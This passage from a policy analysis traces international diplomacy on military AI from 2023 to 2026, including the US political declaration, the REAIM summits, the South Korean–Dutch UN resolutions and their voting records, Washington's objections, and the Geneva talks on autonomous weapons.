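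The United States and China have meanwhile continued to discuss military AI with each other. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### What the membership lists show

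REAIM may have spread the declaration's ideas to governments that would not have signed an American text. Alternatively, the two processes may have competed for the same governments' attention and weakened each other.

| Text | United States | China | Israel | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to Action (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
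| Pathways to Action (2026) | No | No | No | Yes |

The names of the supporting states are more useful than the totals, since the Blueprint's 61 supporters barely exceed the declaration's 58. At least eight states that endorsed Pathways were not on the U.S. State Department's list of November 2023: Ghana, Kenya, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Switzerland. Some may have joined the declaration later, since the American list grew by about a dozen over the following year. Still, in March 2024 Depp had named Norway and the Philippines as the allies Washington most needed to recruit, and both later endorsed a REAIM text that contains most of the declaration's measures. Kenya also co-hosted the Seoul summit.

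Israel endorsed the declaration but none of the three REAIM documents, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia also endorsed the declaration but are missing from Spain's list.

Few governments chose between the two processes. At least 26 of the 45 states behind Pathways had also endorsed the declaration, including South Korea, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands. The timing also does not fit competition between the two, because REAIM's support peaked in September 2024, when the declaration's working groups were supposed to be active, and fell in 2026, when those groups seem to have lapsed. Membership lists do not measure effort, though. The same few officials in a small foreign ministry may have had to prepare for both the Maryland and Seoul meetings in 2024, and the lists would not show what they had to put aside.

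This evidence favors the first reading, though the declaration's general ideas spread more widely than its specific measures. The 2024 REAIM text drew wide support for the general ideas but left testing and training for later discussion. The 2026 text included most of the specific measures, and 16 fewer states supported it. Russia was outside the process throughout, as the organizers did not invite it to The Hague or Seoul.

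## Why did South Korea take military AI to the United Nations, and how has Washington responded?

South Korea and the Netherlands brought military AI to the UN two months after the Seoul summit. On 6 November 2024 the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, adopted their draft resolution on military AI and what it means for peace and security. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on the subject. The United States voted in favor in 2024 but voted against the follow-up a year later, under President Trump.

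The resolution is not binding. Its opening paragraph, in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. According to the South Korean foreign ministry's summary, *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024), the rest says that states should seek the benefits of military AI and limit its risks, narrow the gap between developed and developing countries, and involve academia and civil society. The sponsors also asked the Secretary-General for a report on the views of states and others. The ministry's summary includes no equivalent of the US declaration's measures on testing, documentation or safeguards.

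### How it differs from the talks on autonomous weapons

The UN already had a forum for lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Government experts discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Korean-Dutch resolution covers far more, including software for intelligence, logistics and command decisions, and the Secretary-General's report was to focus on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The resolution's scope is therefore close to that of the declaration.

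The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, while the General Assembly votes. The Geneva talks could also lead to a treaty, whereas the Dutch delegate told the First Committee in 2025 that the sponsors of the military AI resolution had no fixed endpoint in mind. Autonomous weapons have their own General Assembly resolution, which passed in 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

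### Seoul's reasons

The first reason South Korea gave was that the two AI resolutions the General Assembly had adopted earlier in 2024, one from the United States and one from China, covered only civilian uses. The ministry also presented the new text as a continuation of REAIM. It said the two governments had been working on the text since early 2024, before the Seoul summit.

A year later, Kim (2025), South Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the choice of committee in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*. He argued that the First Committee had "an important role to play" because it is responsible for disarmament and international peace. He also wanted to keep up the momentum from a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened that September, in which about 80 states and observers took part.

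Prestige also mattered. The ministry noted in 2024 that South Korea had led only two other First Committee resolutions since joining the UN in 1991, and it called the country a "Global Pivotal State".

The UN also let South Korea reach governments that had stayed out of its other projects. India signed neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint, but it voted for the 2025 resolution. Egypt joined the core group of states that helped prepare the text. Voting for a resolution requires less of a government than endorsing ten measures for its own army. This probably explains much of the difference between the declaration's 58 endorsers and the more than 160 votes at the UN.

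By endorsing the declaration, South Korea committed to engaging the rest of the international community, including in other forums. The UN resolution fits that commitment well, but there is little evidence that South Korea went to the UN because of it. The ministry did not mention the declaration when it announced the first vote. Its *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) does not mention the declaration either, although it names REAIM and the UN resolution together as evidence of South Korea's leadership.

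### What South Korea told the Secretary-General

South Korea wrote its 2025 paper, compared above with the declaration's measures, in response to the request for a report. It began with the benefits, writing that AI could help troops tell combatants from civilians, help peacekeepers monitor ceasefires, and help nuclear inspectors find anomalies in large amounts of data. South Korea was already testing a "Smart Camp" with its Hanbit unit, which serves in the UN mission in South Sudan. The risks it listed include outputs nobody can explain, cyberattacks that poison data, and help for people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

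In the paper, South Korea called it "premature" to create legally binding instruments before states agree on what responsible military AI means. It warned that too much emphasis on risk could stifle innovation, and asked for flexible rules, support for developing countries and a role for industry.

The paper devotes a long paragraph to REAIM, describing it as an "incubator" for expertise and dialogue, but mentions the declaration only in passing. South Korea called the two "mutually reinforcing and complementary".

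### The votes

All UN members sit on both the First Committee and the General Assembly, but attendance varies, so the counts differ.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | New request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 November, with "overwhelming support" | 24 December | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2025 | 6 November: 163 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | 1 December: 167 for, 5 against | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 |
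| 2026 | 30 October: 171 for | | A "structured dialogue" on responsible military use |

The chair read out the 2025 committee count, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) has the same figures. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 166 in favor and lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The Assembly count comes from the United Nations.

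Russia had also voted against the 2024 text. Its delegate said in 2025 that the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, which has no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. He objected to the references to REAIM, which he called non-inclusive, and said the risks were exaggerated. He also thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

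Some supporters had doubts too. Mexico also complained that "responsible" had no agreed definition, and said the sponsors had resisted clear language on human control. Egypt also wanted stronger wording on human control, and thought the text should not treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers. The sponsors had kept the text general enough for both countries to vote for it.

China did not vote against the Korean-Dutch resolution, which concerns how armies use technology, in 2025. It also promotes its own UN resolution on access to technology through international cooperation in its peaceful use. The General Assembly adopted that resolution for the fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman used the occasion to criticize export controls.

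### Washington's objection

Explaining the 2025 vote, the American delegate said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked being a step toward a global regime with centralized control over the technology and over American "war fighters", and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States also rejected the reference to human rights law as irrelevant to the topic.

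The resolution's main new element was a three-day meeting, open to companies and campaigners as well as states, after which UN staff would write a factual summary. It gave the UN no control over anyone's AI, and the secretariat put the extra cost at about $77,600. But the Americans were objecting to where the process might lead. That worry has some basis, because participants at the meeting discussed a binding ban on using AI for targeting. However, South Korea itself considered binding rules premature, and the decisions of an informal exchange are not binding.

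The US objection to the reference to human rights law was new. The United States had voted for the 2024 text, which contained the same reference. India, which also rejects applying human rights law to armed conflict, abstained on the two paragraphs concerned but voted for the resolution as a whole. The United States could have done the same if the legal point had been its main concern.

Washington and Seoul have similar views on regulating military AI. Both worry about stifling innovation, and neither wants binding rules now. They disagree mostly about whether the UN is the right place to discuss the issue.

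The United States has taken part in some UN discussions of technology and security. At the same committee meeting, it joined the consensus on a permanent UN forum for cybersecurity. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set up a center on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). But in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against creating a UN scientific panel on AI, AP (2026) reported.

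### Geneva in 2026

The United States did not attend the informal exchange on 15–17 June. Participants heard about the Maven Smart System, software that had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier in the year. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and could lead to unintended escalation. Their proposals ranged from the targeting ban to exchanges of information, but they reached no consensus, and Russia opposed anything binding. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most agreed only that further consultations would be useful.

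In September, negotiators in the separate talks on autonomous weapons also met in Geneva. On 26 September the Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that American and Russian diplomats had led the removal of several safeguards from the draft in the last 15 hours of negotiations. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, summarized the report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The deleted passages would have required:

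- AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way;
- users to take ethical considerations into account;
- a human to review targets selected by AI before an attack.

Three of the sources said the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could respond. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the Post's questions. The account therefore relies on unnamed people whose governments are also unknown, some of whom may have been on the losing side.

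If the account is accurate, the American negotiators removed clauses that, as the Post noted, resembled parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. That policy may soon change. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. A weaker version would undercut the main American example of how to carry out measure C of the declaration, on senior oversight.

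The autonomous weapons talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but their proposal failed. Activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

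### The declaration in American policy, and Seoul's answer

The American delegate said in November 2025 that Washington would welcome engagement on military AI "outside the UN". The delegate did not mention the declaration, though it would have been an obvious example. The delegate did credit the Pentagon with being the first military to adopt a policy on autonomy in weapons and ethical principles for AI.

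Leaving the declaration out of the speech did not amount to withdrawing from it. The speech was a short explanation of one vote, and a delegate might omit the declaration without meaning anything by it. But the working groups also appear to have lapsed, and together these facts suggest that the administration had little interest in using the declaration. The United States also stayed out of the A Coruña document, another text from outside the UN, so its objections extend beyond the UN.

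South Korea has publicly continued its effort at the United Nations. Lee (2025), in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*, reported that after the 2025 vote the foreign ministry emphasized the 64 co-sponsors and its "gradual approach". The account does not mention that the United States, South Korea's main ally, had voted no. At the June exchange, which the Americans skipped, South Korean ambassador Song Si-Jin proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps for the Assembly.

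The sponsors returned to the First Committee that fall with the proposal for a structured dialogue. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reported that 171 states supported it, eight more than in the committee's vote a year earlier. That total alone does not show whether the United States, Russia or China changed its vote.
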